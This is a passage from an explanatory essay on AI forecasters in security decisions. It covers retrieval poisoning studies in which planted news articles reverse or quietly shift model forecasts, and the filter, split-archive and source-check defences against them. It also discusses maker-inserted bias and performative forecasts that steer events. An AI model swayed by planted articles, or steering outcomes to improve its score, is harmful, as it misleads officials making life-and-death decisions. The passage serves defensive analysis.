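Lu and Zhang's results include a more worrying case, in which planted articles improved a forecaster's score. Five articles pushing towards "yes" worsened its Brier score from 0.250 to 0.451, but five pushing towards "no" improved it to 0.217, because only 15% of the questions resolved "yes" and the forecaster had been giving "yes" too high a probability. A government preparing a surprise attack would plant news that pushes towards "no". Since most of the attacks that agencies ask about never happen, that news could improve a forecaster's record.

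An attacker may also care about only one question. If poisoning lowers the forecast probability of an attack from 14% to 9% and the attack happens, the Brier score on that question worsens from 0.74 to 0.83. Averaged over 200 questions, the difference is about 0.0004, which is too small to notice.

### A shift of five points

The 14% forecast matters because the ministry in the earlier examples closes its embassy above 10%.

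In Lu and Zhang's test, one article raised forecasts by 13 points on average, for a forecaster whose usual answer was about 49%. Probabilities near zero have less room to move, so it is fairer to compare odds. Going from 49% to 62% multiplies the odds by about 1.7. If an article pushing the other way is equally strong, it divides the odds by 1.7:

14% is odds of 0.163, and 0.163 / 1.7 = 0.096, which is a probability of about 9%

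The embassy stays open. If the attack comes, the ministry loses ten times what it would have lost by closing. The calculation is rough, because it applies an average from weak models to a different part of the scale, but it shows how small a change the attacker needs. Neither study's count of reversed forecasts would include this one, because it stayed below 50%. A five-point change is also hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, since two runs of Lu and Zhang's forecaster with nothing planted differed by six points on average.

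An agency can make the variation smaller by averaging many runs, which makes a real change easier to spot but doesn't remove it.

### What the defences stop and what they cost

Zhang and Stadie tried the two strongest published defences. The first is a filter, in which the model reads each passage on its own before forecasting and discards any it judges to be fabricated. This cut reversals from 74% to 23%, about the rate at which share-price forecasts reverse with no false article in view. The filter removed nearly all the false articles, but also 34% of the genuine passages and 47% of the genuine articles that were new to the forecaster. Because the losses are worst for fresh news, which includes warnings of an attack, an agency using this filter could easily discard the first true report of a mobilisation.

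The second defence splits the archive into eight parts at random. Eight separate runs each search one part, and the system reports the median of their forecasts. One false article can be in only one part, so it can distort only one run's forecast, which can hardly move the median of eight. Reversals fell from 82% to 14%. This defence discards no articles, but each run searches less of the news, and the forecasts moved about a third less in response to genuine new stories.

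Both defences also changed decisions when nobody was attacking. The filter changed 27% of decisions, while rerunning the undefended forecaster changed 18%. Splitting the archive changed 21%, compared with 9% for a second run.

An attacker who knows about either defence can get round it cheaply. False articles that stay close to genuine reporting often pass the filter, and a larger number of articles reaches more parts of the archive. Zhang and Stadie therefore combined the two, filtering inside each of the eight parts. The table shows the share of opposing forecasts that reversed when the systems did their own searching:

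| Planted articles | Split archive only | Split archive and filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 invented | 15% | 11% |
| 4 invented | 38% | 11% |
| 4 closer to genuine reporting | 17% | 7% |
| 16 closer to genuine reporting | 26% | 18% |

A second run with no planted articles reversed 9% of forecasts, so the combination held against four articles of either kind. With sixteen articles, 18% of forecasts reversed. Zhang and Stadie had decided beforehand that a clear rise of at least ten points over the result for four would count as failure, and by that test the combination failed. That slightly overstates the result, because 18% is not reliably different from 9% with only 42 questions. It is also still far better than the result with no defence and a forecaster that reads the article every time.

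The combination threw out 39% of the genuine passages and changed 29% of decisions on days with no attack. The share of forecasts too weak to act on rose from 62% to 76%. Each forecast also took 48 calls to the model instead of one. At the price Zhang and Stadie report for a single-search forecast, that comes to about 15 cents, which is trivial for a government, so the main drawback is the loss of genuine news.

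Lu and Zhang tried a similar idea with their small models, making one forecast for each article and taking the median. With one planted article, the share of forecasts that crossed the line fell to 18%, not far above noise. With five it was still 52%, because most of the separate forecasts were based on planted articles. In this test the defence also improved accuracy when there was no attack, with the Brier score going from 0.250 to 0.222, apparently because these small models had been raising their probabilities whenever they read more articles, whatever the articles reported.

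The simplest defence tested was a list of approved publishers. Keeping only the 2,000 most common outlets in the collection reduced the effect of articles from unknown websites to noise and left accuracy unchanged. But the list relied on the name attached to each article, and when the planted articles carried an approved name, 77% of forecasts crossed the line again. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russian impersonation of trusted news outlets rose by 850% in a year. Zhang and Stadie add that a list would probably include paid press-release services, which publish more or less whatever a customer pays for.

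Fact-checking works better in tests than it would in a crisis. Schlichtkrull gave 19 models 60 invented scenarios in which a search had returned a misleading document, and asked them whether to include it in a summary for the user. On average they included it 89% of the time. When Schlichtkrull supplied a sentence refuting the document and a critical note about its source, 18 of the 19 included it 10% of the time or less. Claude Sonnet 4's inclusion rate fell from 62% to zero.

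But Schlichtkrull wrote those refutations knowing what was false. The paper reports that the best automated fact-checkers get 60% to 65% of real claims right, and a newly invented event won't have a fact-check yet. The notes about sources are more promising because an agency can write them in advance. They also cut the rate more than the refutations did for every model. Models may ignore a publisher's name alone but still respond to a plain warning that an outlet is unreliable.

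### An archive the agency controls

Splitting the archive works only when the forecaster's operator holds the archive. A system that searches the open web can filter what it finds but can't divide the web into eight parts, so the systems that search most widely have the weakest defences. This is a strong reason for an intelligence agency to collect its own news and have its forecaster search that collection, even though a smaller collection will miss things.

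The agency can then check that each article really came from the outlet named on it. It can fetch stories directly from the publisher's site, or take a feed that the publisher signs cryptographically, and record when each item arrived. Lu and Zhang call for such origin checks because labels are easy to fake. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, still lists reliable tracking of where evidence comes from among the needs of systems that retrieve documents, so an agency would have to build some of this itself.

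Origin checks stop impersonation and keep a week-old website from passing as a newspaper, but they don't show that a story is true. Propaganda published by hostile state media would pass, as would an honest newspaper's mistakes. The altered map of the front line at Myrnohrad came from the genuine website of the Institute for the Study of War. A strict list of approved sources would also exclude small local outlets that may be the only ones reporting from a remote province, so it would be better to mark those as unverified than to delete them.

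Zhang and Stadie suggest, but have not tested, giving less weight to events that only one source has reported. This would let the system act on doubts that its supervisor already writes down. But true warnings often start with one source, and a rule that always discounted single-source reports would make the forecaster slow when speed matters. Copies of one story under several names would have to count as one source, or an attacker could supply the confirmation too.

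A safer rule, as with market prices, is to produce two forecasts, one using only material whose origin the agency has checked and one that also uses open news. Suppose the first is 14%, the second is 4%, and the ministry closes the embassy above 10%. The decision then depends on the open news, so analysts should check that news before anyone relies on it. They can remove the open items one at a time to see which one lowers the forecast, then check that item against satellite pictures or call someone on the spot. If both forecasts are above 10%, the embassy closes either way and the checking can wait.

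The gap doesn't show which forecast is right. Open news may be moving the number because it contains something the agency missed, which is the reason for reading it. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, a false article reversed 72% of forecasts about the next seven days and 54% of those about the next thirty, so the effect was stronger where there is less time for checking.

Secret files need the same treatment. Outsiders can't post articles on a classified network, but a hostile service can feed a false report to an informant, and the forecaster would find that report as easily as a newspaper story. Analysts normally record how reliable each informant has been. The forecaster should see that record along with the report, and a written warning if the record is poor.

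### Tampering by the model's maker

None of this helps if the fault is in the model itself. A company could train its model to underrate the chance that a particular country will attack, either by its own choice or under pressure from a government. There would be no false article to find, and the forecasts with and without open news would both be wrong in the same direction. Similar concern about a maker's control over its models was part of the American government's case against Anthropic, which an appeals court accepted in 2026.

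Developers' choices affect how easily planted news moves a forecaster, even when nobody intends harm. When the false article opposed the share-price forecast, Grok 4.20 followed the article 97% of the time, compared with 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash. When Zhang and Stadie used Grok 4.20 in the AIA Forecaster design, reversals rose from 54% to 96%. The four models they tested were almost identical on the market questions, at 73% to 77%, so an agency would have to measure susceptibility to false news on its own kind of question.

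An agency can run the same questions through models from several makers and investigate any subject on which one model keeps disagreeing with the rest. It can also run a fixed copy of an open model on its own computers. The maker then can't change that copy, but the effects of whatever went into its training remain. After each update to a model it doesn't host, the agency should repeat a private set of questions and compare the new answers with the old ones. The set should include questions about the countries the agency worries about most, because a bias confined to one country would barely show in a general test.

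Agreement between models from different companies is weaker evidence than it looks, because the companies train them on much of the same public text. The pro-Kremlin pages that DFRLab found were in an archive open to all of these companies.

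## What happens when a forecast changes the event it forecasts?

Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 40% chance that a neighbouring state will attack this month. The government responds by moving two brigades to the border, and the neighbour gives up its plan. Because the warning prevented the attack, the forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.16, which is worse than the 0.0025 for a forecaster who said 5%.

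This will happen again in later crises. Suppose reinforcing the border always cuts the chance of attack from 40% to 5%, and the government reinforces whenever it gets a 40% forecast. The forecaster who gives these warnings will have an average Brier score of 0.17 (lower is better), while a complacent one who always says 5% will average about 0.05. The complacent forecaster scores better only because the government follows the other one. If the government followed the complacent forecaster instead, 40% of the crises would end in an attack and that forecaster would average about 0.36.

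The methods that improved forecasts in IARPA's tournament would make this problem worse. A formula that favors forecasters with good records would give more weight to the complacent forecaster. If past forecasts of 40% came true 5% of the time, an adjustment fitted to those results would cut the next 40% forecast to 5%. If the government reinforces the border only when the forecast is above 10%, it would then not reinforce, and the true chance of attack would go back to 40%.

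Some warnings don't prevent the event they forecast. According to The Cipher Brief, American officials declassified intelligence about Russia's coming invasion of Ukraine and the CIA's director flew to Moscow to deliver the warning, but Russia invaded anyway in February 2022. A forecast that gave the invasion a high probability would have scored well because the warning failed. An agency should therefore record what anyone did because of each forecast, and leave warnings that led to action out of its ordinary average scores.

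### Forecasts that allow for their own effects

A self-affecting forecast changes the chance of the event it describes because people act on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a prediction "stable" if it is still the best one after people have reacted to it.

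Suppose that when a government announces a forecast *p*, the chance of attack becomes 0.5 − 0.4*p*, because a higher forecast brings more reinforcements. Announcing 50% cuts the chance to 30%. Announcing 30% leaves it at 38%. The forecast is right only if

*p* = 0.5 − 0.4*p*, so 1.4*p* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.357

The self-consistent forecast is about 36%. A forecaster who started at 50% and kept correcting the number to match the results would reach it in a few rounds.

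Now suppose that the rival takes alarm as a sign of hostile plans, and the chance of attack is 0.05 + 0.8*p*. The only accurate forecast is then *p* = 0.05/0.2, or 25%, which is five times the 5% risk there would have been with no alarm. If the forecaster starts at 5% and updates once a day, the forecast rises to 9%, then 12%, then 15%, and is within a point of 25% after two weeks, although nothing has happened except the forecasts and the reactions to them.

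The Brier score gives no warning of this, and it can reward worse behaviour. In the case of the alarmed rival:

| Announced forecast | Resulting chance of attack | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 85% | 0.15 |

The honest forecast scores worst of the three. A forecaster who announces that war is certain makes war so likely that the forecast is usually right. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a later review of the field, distinguishes learning to predict people from steering them. Both can reduce a forecaster's errors. A developer that trained an AI forecaster on the scores of its own published forecasts could unintentionally reward it for steering. Wars are too rare for this to matter much in training, but forecasts of protests or currency crises might resolve often enough.

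Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces this problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible because people would react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that self-consistent forecasts, which remain accurate after people react to them, exist, but they did not show how to find them. Perdomo shows that a forecaster can find them efficiently from data, even when people react abruptly, if the forecaster may randomise.

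Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can be accurate but undesirable. The government that reinforces only when the forecast is above 10% is an example. Any forecast up to 10% leads to a 40% chance of attack, and any higher forecast leads to a 5% chance, so no single number is right. But a forecaster could announce 10.1% in six crises out of seven and 9.9% in the seventh. Attacks would then follow 10% of the time (5% × 6/7 + 40% × 1/7), and anyone who rounded the forecasts to the nearest percentage point would find them perfectly calibrated. But the country would suffer twice as many attacks as if it always reinforced.

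The arithmetic depends on knowing how the rival will react, which nobody knows precisely. If the 0.8 in the example were 0.9, the self-consistent forecast would be 50%, and at 0.95 it would be 100%. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same predictions always cause the same reactions, but a government that has seen two false alarms may react differently to a third. Their method suits a bank that makes thousands of loans much better than a ministry that faces a serious crisis every few years.

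### The Soviet search for signs of a first strike

In the early 1980s the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, ran a programme to detect preparations for an American nuclear attack. The programme, called RYaN from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", combined a computer model with reports from KGB stations abroad.

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was declassified in 2015, gives the fullest American account of the model. About 200 KGB employees supplied the model with data on 40,000 weighted items, including the Soviet budget, labour force and currency reserves. The model rated Soviet power relative to American power, which was fixed at 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and treated 40 as a critical threshold. By 1984 the rating was 45. The Politburo, the country's ruling committee,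 reportedly received the results monthly.

The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might strike if it ever became strong enough. The model therefore measured relative strength, and they read the result as a warning about American intentions. A fall in Soviet currency reserves could have moved the result closer to a warning without any change in American plans. The Board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because it seemed scientific and almost all of them had trained as engineers.

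According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, Moscow required its officers to report alarming information even if they doubted it, became alarmed by their reports, and then asked for more. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer published East German files in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, including the KGB's later catalogue of 292 warning signs. Officers were to watch the White House car park and blood banks, and to look for the mass slaughter of cattle. Several of the signs, such as large movements of troops by air and changes in military communications, would also appear during an ordinary NATO exercise.

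NATO held such an exercise, Able Archer 83, from 7 to 11 November 1983, to rehearse the release of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air force in Europe, advised against raising the American alert level in response. In terms of the example above, his advice stopped one side's alarm from raising the other's.

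Historians dispute how close this came to war. In a study for the CIA, Fischer (1997) concluded that the Soviet fears were probably genuine, and Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that worries about war reached the Politburo and the General Staff that autumn. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, accepts that relations were tense but argues that Soviet leaders never mistook the exercise for an attack or considered striking first. According to Miles, RYaN was still a research project in 1983, and a KGB chief told the East Germans a month before the exercise that the central decisions about it had not yet been made. The claim that it nearly caused a war rests mostly on Gordievsky's recollections.

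The Board dated the computer model to 1979, which seems to contradict Miles, but the two may be describing different parts of the programme. The Board wrote that the model's influence on the Politburo "is not clear". The evidence for a loop in the KGB's reporting is fairly good, since the instructions and the catalogue survive, but the evidence that the loop brought the world close to nuclear war is much weaker.

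An AI forecaster could fall into the same loop. If it raises its probability of attack, the agency will probably order more searches for signs of attack, and more searching finds more signs. The forecaster should use the share of searches that found something, not the number of reports, and look equally hard for signs of peace.

The Board mainly criticized American analysts, who in 1984 "strongly" denied that Soviet leaders feared an imminent conflict. It wanted estimates to put numbers on both the chance that each plausible explanation was true and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Even a one-in-five chance that the Soviet fears were real would have justified modest precautions during exercises.

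### One forecast for each possible action

A government can avoid much of this problem by asking for a separate conditional forecast for each action it might take. In the opening example, the forecaster would give a 40% chance of attack if the government does nothing and 5% if it reinforces. If the government reinforces and no attack comes, only the 5% forecast counts, and it scores 0.0025. The forecaster also doesn't have to predict what the government will do, because each forecast assumes a particular action.

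A government's choice can reveal what it knows. Suppose it reinforces only when it has secret evidence of an attack. With such evidence, the chance of attack is 60% if the government does nothing and 30% if it reinforces. Without it, the chances are 2% and 1%. Reinforcing halves the risk in both situations. An outside forecaster who hasn't seen the evidence should still say 30% if the government reinforces and 2% if it doesn't. Both forecasts are correct, but a minister who read them as the effects of the two policies would wrongly conclude that reinforcing makes an attack fifteen times as likely.

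Alexander reports that AI forecasters might get around this problem by conditioning on many more facts at once. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people to work through but manageable for a machine. If the risk still falls when only the government's action changes, the action is probably the cause. At least one company already does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method can't adjust for a fact that the forecaster hasn't been told, so in this example the secret evidence would have to be one of the ten.

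### Letting the forecasts choose

In a decision market, the sponsor opens a conditional market for each option and commits to a rule for choosing between them, usually to pick the option with the best forecast. Hanson has proposed governing this way and calls it "futarchy". If the government commits to the rule and ignores everything else, its choice no longer reveals any secrets, but the rule gives forecasters a reason to lie.

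*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) contains an example that can be adapted to a ministry choosing between two peace plans. Plan A would produce a ceasefire 50% of the time and plan B 25% of the time. The ministry will choose the plan with the higher forecast, and it pays its forecaster by Brier score, where lower is better. If she is honest, the ministry picks plan A, and her expected score is 0.25. If she says that plan A has only a 20% chance, the ministry picks plan B, which is easier to predict, and her expected score improves to 0.19. Her forecast for plan B is exactly right, and nobody can test her forecast for plan A because the ministry never tries it. Similarly, *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that, in some decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the outcome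 can profit by causing a worse choice.

Choosing partly at random removes the incentive to misreport, as *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains. Suppose the ministry picks the better-rated plan 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time, and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the plan it picked. Scores on the less likely plan are then multiplied by ten, which offsets how rarely the ministry picks it. Her expected total is 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375 whichever plan she makes the favourite. Saying 20% for plan A would raise that total by 0.09, and lower is better, so she does best by telling the truth. As with the logarithmic rule, this holds for a forecaster who reports only once. The random draw also doesn't depend on secret information, so the results show what each plan causes.

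The drawback is that the ministry must sometimes choose the plan it believes is worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) tries to avoid this by scoring forecasters on a proxy, something the sponsor can observe whichever option it chooses. The method depends on finding a good proxy, which is hard when the question is whether a rival would back down.

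No minister will leave a border undefended at random one time in ten to improve forecasts. Randomising is more realistic when the options look about equally good. If closing an embassy costs 10 and would avert a loss of 100, as in the earlier examples, then keeping it open at a forecast of 11% loses only 1 more on average than closing it. Randomising is easier still for small, repeated decisions, such as which cargoes to inspect or which district gets an aid programme first. These decisions would also give an agency enough cases to learn whether its forecaster can distinguish causes from correlations.

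### Replaying history in a strategy game

IARPA's FOCUS programme (Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings) dealt with questions about how past events would have differed, for instance if a government had acted differently on a certain date. IARPA wanted better answers because agencies draw their lessons from them. When an inquiry blames a failure on an unchecked assumption, this implies that checking it would have prevented the failure. Nobody can rerun a real crisis to see what another choice would have led to, so FOCUS tested people on simulations. IARPA's summary of the programme, *Intelligence Value*, reports that hundreds of people forecast outcomes in complex simulations and that FOCUS improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but it gives no figures.

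*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) does something similar with AI, using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which rival civilisations build cities, trade and fight. A model reads a report on a game at turn 60 and forecasts what will happen over the next 30 to 210 turns. The researchers then continue the game and score the forecasts. They can also change one thing in a copy of the saved game, such as giving a civilisation 500 more gold, and continue from there to see what the change caused.

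Ordinary forecasts were poor at long range. Nine models had an average Brier score of 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for forecasts 210 turns ahead. The second score is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. A related analysis found that, at the longest ranges, about half of the civilisations' treasuries ended up below levels that the model had given them only a 10% chance of missing. Relying on a forecaster that underestimated the chance of collapse that badly would be dangerous for a ministry.

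For causal forecasts, Lee and colleagues tested only two changes, the gold and a switch to republican government. They report that all nine models improved on average when told about the change, but only by 0.013 to 0.062. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the question included a dummy condition, but its score worsened to 0.360 when the condition was a real switch to a republic. So the conditional wording did not confuse the model, but the model handled the consequences of a real change badly.

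Lee and colleagues present these tests as demonstrations, and the models are older than the best ones available in late 2026. But evidence from real-world questions supports the same conclusion. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found in about late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they partly misunderstood the conditional questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement and think the systems are still behind the best superforecasters on these questions. Until there are better results, an agency should trust an AI forecaster's predictions of what will happen more than its predictions of what would happen if the agency took a particular action.

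Freeciv games also leave out the hardest part of the problem, which is how an adversary reacts to a forecast. The computer players follow fixed rules and never see the forecasts, so forecasts can't alarm them. A war game with human players would be more realistic. The organisers could show one team's forecast to the other team in a random half of the sessions, then compare how often war breaks out in each half.

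### When forecasters read one another

Forecasts can also change other forecasts. AI forecasters use market prices, and AI systems also trade in markets, so an AI forecaster may treat a price set by other AI systems as independent evidence.

Suppose that attacks follow 10% of similar build-ups, and that one news report should multiply the odds of an attack by 1.5, which raises the probability to 14%. Every trader in the market is an AI forecaster that has read this report. Because other traders may know something more, each forecaster also looks at the market price and multiplies the odds in its 14% estimate by the square root of the shift from the original odds to those implied by the price. The price rises from 14% to 17%, then 18%, and settles at 20%. The odds are then 2.25 times their original value, or 1.5 squared, because the forecasters have counted the same report twice.

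Machines that average their own forecast with the price do less harm to the forecast, but they hide disagreement. Suppose three machines privately forecast 5%, 10% and 30%, and the price is their average, 15%. If each moves halfway towards the price, their forecasts become 10%, 12.5% and 22.5%. The average is still 15%, but an official now sees three forecasters who roughly agree, and has less reason to ask what the third one had read. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes markets in which traders can report evidence as well as beliefs, since a price alone doesn't reveal the reasons behind it. Two machines could then find out that they had read the same article, although somebody would still have to check that the evidence was real.

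Allied governments may also consult the same model. If five allies used independent forecasters that each missed one attack in five, they would all miss about one attack in 3,000. If they all used one model, they would all miss one attack in five. With different models, the rate would fall somewhere in between. An agency can estimate this rate by checking whether two models made their worst past errors on the same questions. It may gain more from a slightly less accurate second forecaster that makes different mistakes than from a more accurate one that makes the same mistakes. If a shared model's false alarm passed the same threshold in five ministries and all five armies raised their alert level on the same morning, it would look to a rival like a coordinated plan.

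Rivals could also use the same model. This might sometimes help, since two governments that both see a 5% chance of war have some reason to stay calm. But a third country that wanted them to fight could raise both sides' forecasts at once by planting one false report of a border incident.

A government planning an attack could also use its own copy of the model to test cover stories, such as an announced exercise or a cancelled call-up of reservists, and choose the one that keeps the forecast below its neighbour's likely threshold. The neighbour can make this harder by giving its forecaster evidence that the attacker can't see. It should also keep some analysts who forecast without consulting the model, because a cover story designed to fool the model may not fool them.

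## Who may put a machine's probability into a security decision, and who answers for it?

Suppose a minister closes an embassy because an AI forecaster gave a 12% chance of attack. No attack comes, the host country takes offence, and a parliamentary committee asks her why she closed it. She can explain why a 12% risk to her staff was too high, but probably not why the figure was 12% rather than 6%, which would have kept the embassy open under her own rule. The senators who criticised the Policy Analysis Market (PAM) in 2003 raised an early form of this problem, along with others that an AI forecaster avoids.

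### Which of the 2003 objections still apply?

An AI forecaster has no traders, which removes the senators' main moral objection, that the government would be inviting people to profit from deaths. It also removes Daschle's fear that traders would bring about the events they had bet on, and Dorgan's questions about gambling law.

An AI forecaster that reads Polymarket prices gets part of its accuracy from people who bet on battles, some of whom may be using secret information. A government that objects to this can run the system without market prices, though the forecasts on heavily traded questions would probably get worse.

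Dorgan's complaint about insulting the King of Jordan applies more strongly to AI forecasters. PAM would have covered eight countries, and its designers had to choose each contract. An AI forecaster will estimate the probability that anyone an official names will die or be overthrown. At about 15 cents each, the cost of a heavily defended forecast in Zhang and Stadie's tests, daily forecasts for the world's roughly 195 national leaders would cost about $30 a day, so nobody would need to ask Congress for the money.

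Keeping forecasting questions secret avoids insulting foreign rulers, but it also removes the public scrutiny that stopped PAM. Anyone could read PAM's website, whereas outsiders would learn of an offensive question on a classified network only if it leaked. A leaked probability would do more harm than a PAM price because it would look like the government's own estimate rather than the opinion of anonymous bettors.

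Dorgan also thought that no betting system could replace real intelligence work. Handing judgement to a machine is a bigger step than handing it to a market, since a market price summarises what some people think. But legislators could not have questioned PAM's traders either, because DARPA would not have known who they were. Legislators can question an analyst, who risks her job if she has been careless, but a model can't be held accountable in that way, so somebody else has to answer for its probability.

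### Should officials use the number at all?

Refusing a more accurate forecast can lead to deaths. Suppose a foreign ministry gets 100 warnings a year about its embassies, ten of which precede real attacks. Its analysts close the threatened embassy before six of the attacks and raise 20 false alarms. If AI forecasts helped them close it before eight, with no more false alarms, two more attacks a year would hit an empty building. A minister who refused the forecasts on principle would owe the victims' families an explanation. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) quotes a broader version of this argument from the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

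The argument depends on the improvement from six to eight, and nobody has shown an improvement like that for attacks. A forecaster who matches the best humans can still make large errors. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, calculates that a forecaster would earn a top score on ForecastBench by giving 69% to every event that happened and 31% to every event that didn't. The case for using AI forecasts is strongest when the precaution is cheap and reversible and the forecaster has a scored record on similar questions.

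Joel Brenner, who once ran American counterintelligence policy, doubts that machines can do this job. His *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026) argues that AI lacks data on the hardest targets, such as North Korea, and learns only from the past. In 1962 a political disagreement kept American U-2 spy planes from flying over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had put no offensive missiles there, reasoning that it had never done anything like that before.

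The analysts who made that mistake were human, so the example doesn't show that machines are worse. If a forecaster relying on Soviet precedents had given even a 5% chance of missiles, that would have been ample reason to resume the flights, because nuclear weapons were at stake. Brenner also says that the political future can't be reduced to probabilities, but IARPA's tournaments are good evidence against this, since the best forecasters easily beat chance two years in a row. Two of Brenner's other warnings are harder to dismiss. Governments react to one another's moves, which makes politics more difficult to forecast than the weather. And a very capable machine would be persuasive, so officials might struggle to disagree with it when it was wrong.

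Harford objects that making a forecast can itself be valuable. A scenario exercise makes experts and decision makers think through a crisis together, and a minister who only reads "12%" hasn't done that. Harford also cites a finding by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. These are good reasons to keep analysts forecasting, but they don't justify ignoring a more accurate probability when lives depend on it. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, fears that people will stop thinking crises through anyway once the machine's forecasts seem good enough.

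Forecasts can also be used to exercise power. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz's observation that the only sure way to know where people will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. The danger in a security agency is less dramatic. An official who wants to send troops can circulate a forecast of 40% that carries a machine's authority, and colleagues who could have disputed the official's opinion may not know how to challenge the number.

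AI forecasters write out reasons, which the 2003 market would not have done, but those reasons may not be what produced the number. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, the forecaster usually noted that two planted articles contradicted each other but still firmly favored one side. Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* argues that agencies must understand a model's training data, biases and failures, and acknowledges that this conflicts with companies' wish to keep that information private.

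It is more practical for an agency to ask for a forecaster's sources, its record on similar questions, and how the forecast changes when one source is removed than to ask for the training data. Even full access to that data would probably not explain why a forecast was 12% and not 6%. Testing the effect of removing a source is easier with a machine, because an analyst can't forget a report she has read.

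### Keeping an official answerable

The usual compromise is that forecasts inform officials, who remain answerable for their decisions. This is right, but it is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the safest course for an official's career is to follow the forecast, even if every document calls it advisory. An official who loses an embassy after trusting a 4% forecast of an attack can blame the forecast, while one who loses it after overriding a 30% forecast has no excuse.

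One remedy is to make different people answer for the probability and the decision threshold. The head of the agency answers for the 12%, including whether the system had a good record and whether anyone checked its sources. The minister answers for the 10% threshold, above which the ministry closes the embassy. To set it, she has to weigh her staff's lives against the insult to the host country and a week without consular services, which is a political judgement that no forecaster should make for her.

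Crossing the threshold must not trigger action automatically. If officials always act at 10.1% and never at 9.9%, the machine's forecast determines the decision, and an adversary who learns the rule knows how far to push the forecast down to prevent action. The minister should be free to depart from her own threshold, provided she writes down why before anyone knows the outcome.

### What security practitioners think

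The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked security practitioners about AI between 30 April and 15 July 2026, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report the results. It invited 350 people through professional networks and participants' recommendations, and 111 completed the survey. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the American government, with a median of ten years' service. The answers that bear most on forecasting were these:

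| Answer | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis and early warning are among the functions that could gain most from AI | 73% | Everyone |
| AI speeding up decisions beyond what human commanders can control is a top-three military risk | 62% | Everyone |
| Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% | Everyone |
| False or ambiguous warnings from AI are a top risk in nuclear command | 62% | Nuclear section (42 people) |
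| Accepting a machine's answer too readily under time pressure is a top risk in nuclear command | 62% | Nuclear section |
| The risks of bringing AI into nuclear command outweigh the benefits | 50% | Nuclear section |
| Bringing AI into nuclear command is positive | 21% | Nuclear section |

Respondents saw early warning as one of the best uses of AI, but those who answered the nuclear section saw false warnings as one of the worst dangers. In written answers, respondents broadly agreed that AI should help expert judgement and not replace it. Many said that the government can't test AI systems without relying on the companies that sell them, which would make it hard for an agency head to answer for an AI system's probability.

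The percentages are weak evidence about security officials in general. The sample was not random, everyone was based in the United States, and 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, while only 16% named intelligence as an area of expertise. The options appeared in a fixed order, which may have favoured some of them. The project had support from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree it is safe.

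Nearly everyone agrees that humans must make nuclear launch decisions, but AI can still influence those decisions. In a foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, write that AI remains excluded from launch decisions but is entering the systems for sensing, warning and decision support. A president who has ten minutes and a 95% forecast of incoming missiles will formally make the decision, but the forecast will largely determine it. A rule about who decides therefore needs a second rule about which warnings may include a machine's probability and how the president will know when they do.

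### What American analytic standards require

American intelligence agencies already have rules that an AI forecast would have to meet. The Belfer Center (2024) traces them to the intelligence reform act of 2004, which drew on inquiries into the September 11 attacks and into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued the main document, *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Directive 203. It was still on ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, in April 2026.

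Directive 203 requires analysts who express a probability to use one of two sets of words, each with a fixed range:

| Term | Alternative term | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
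| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

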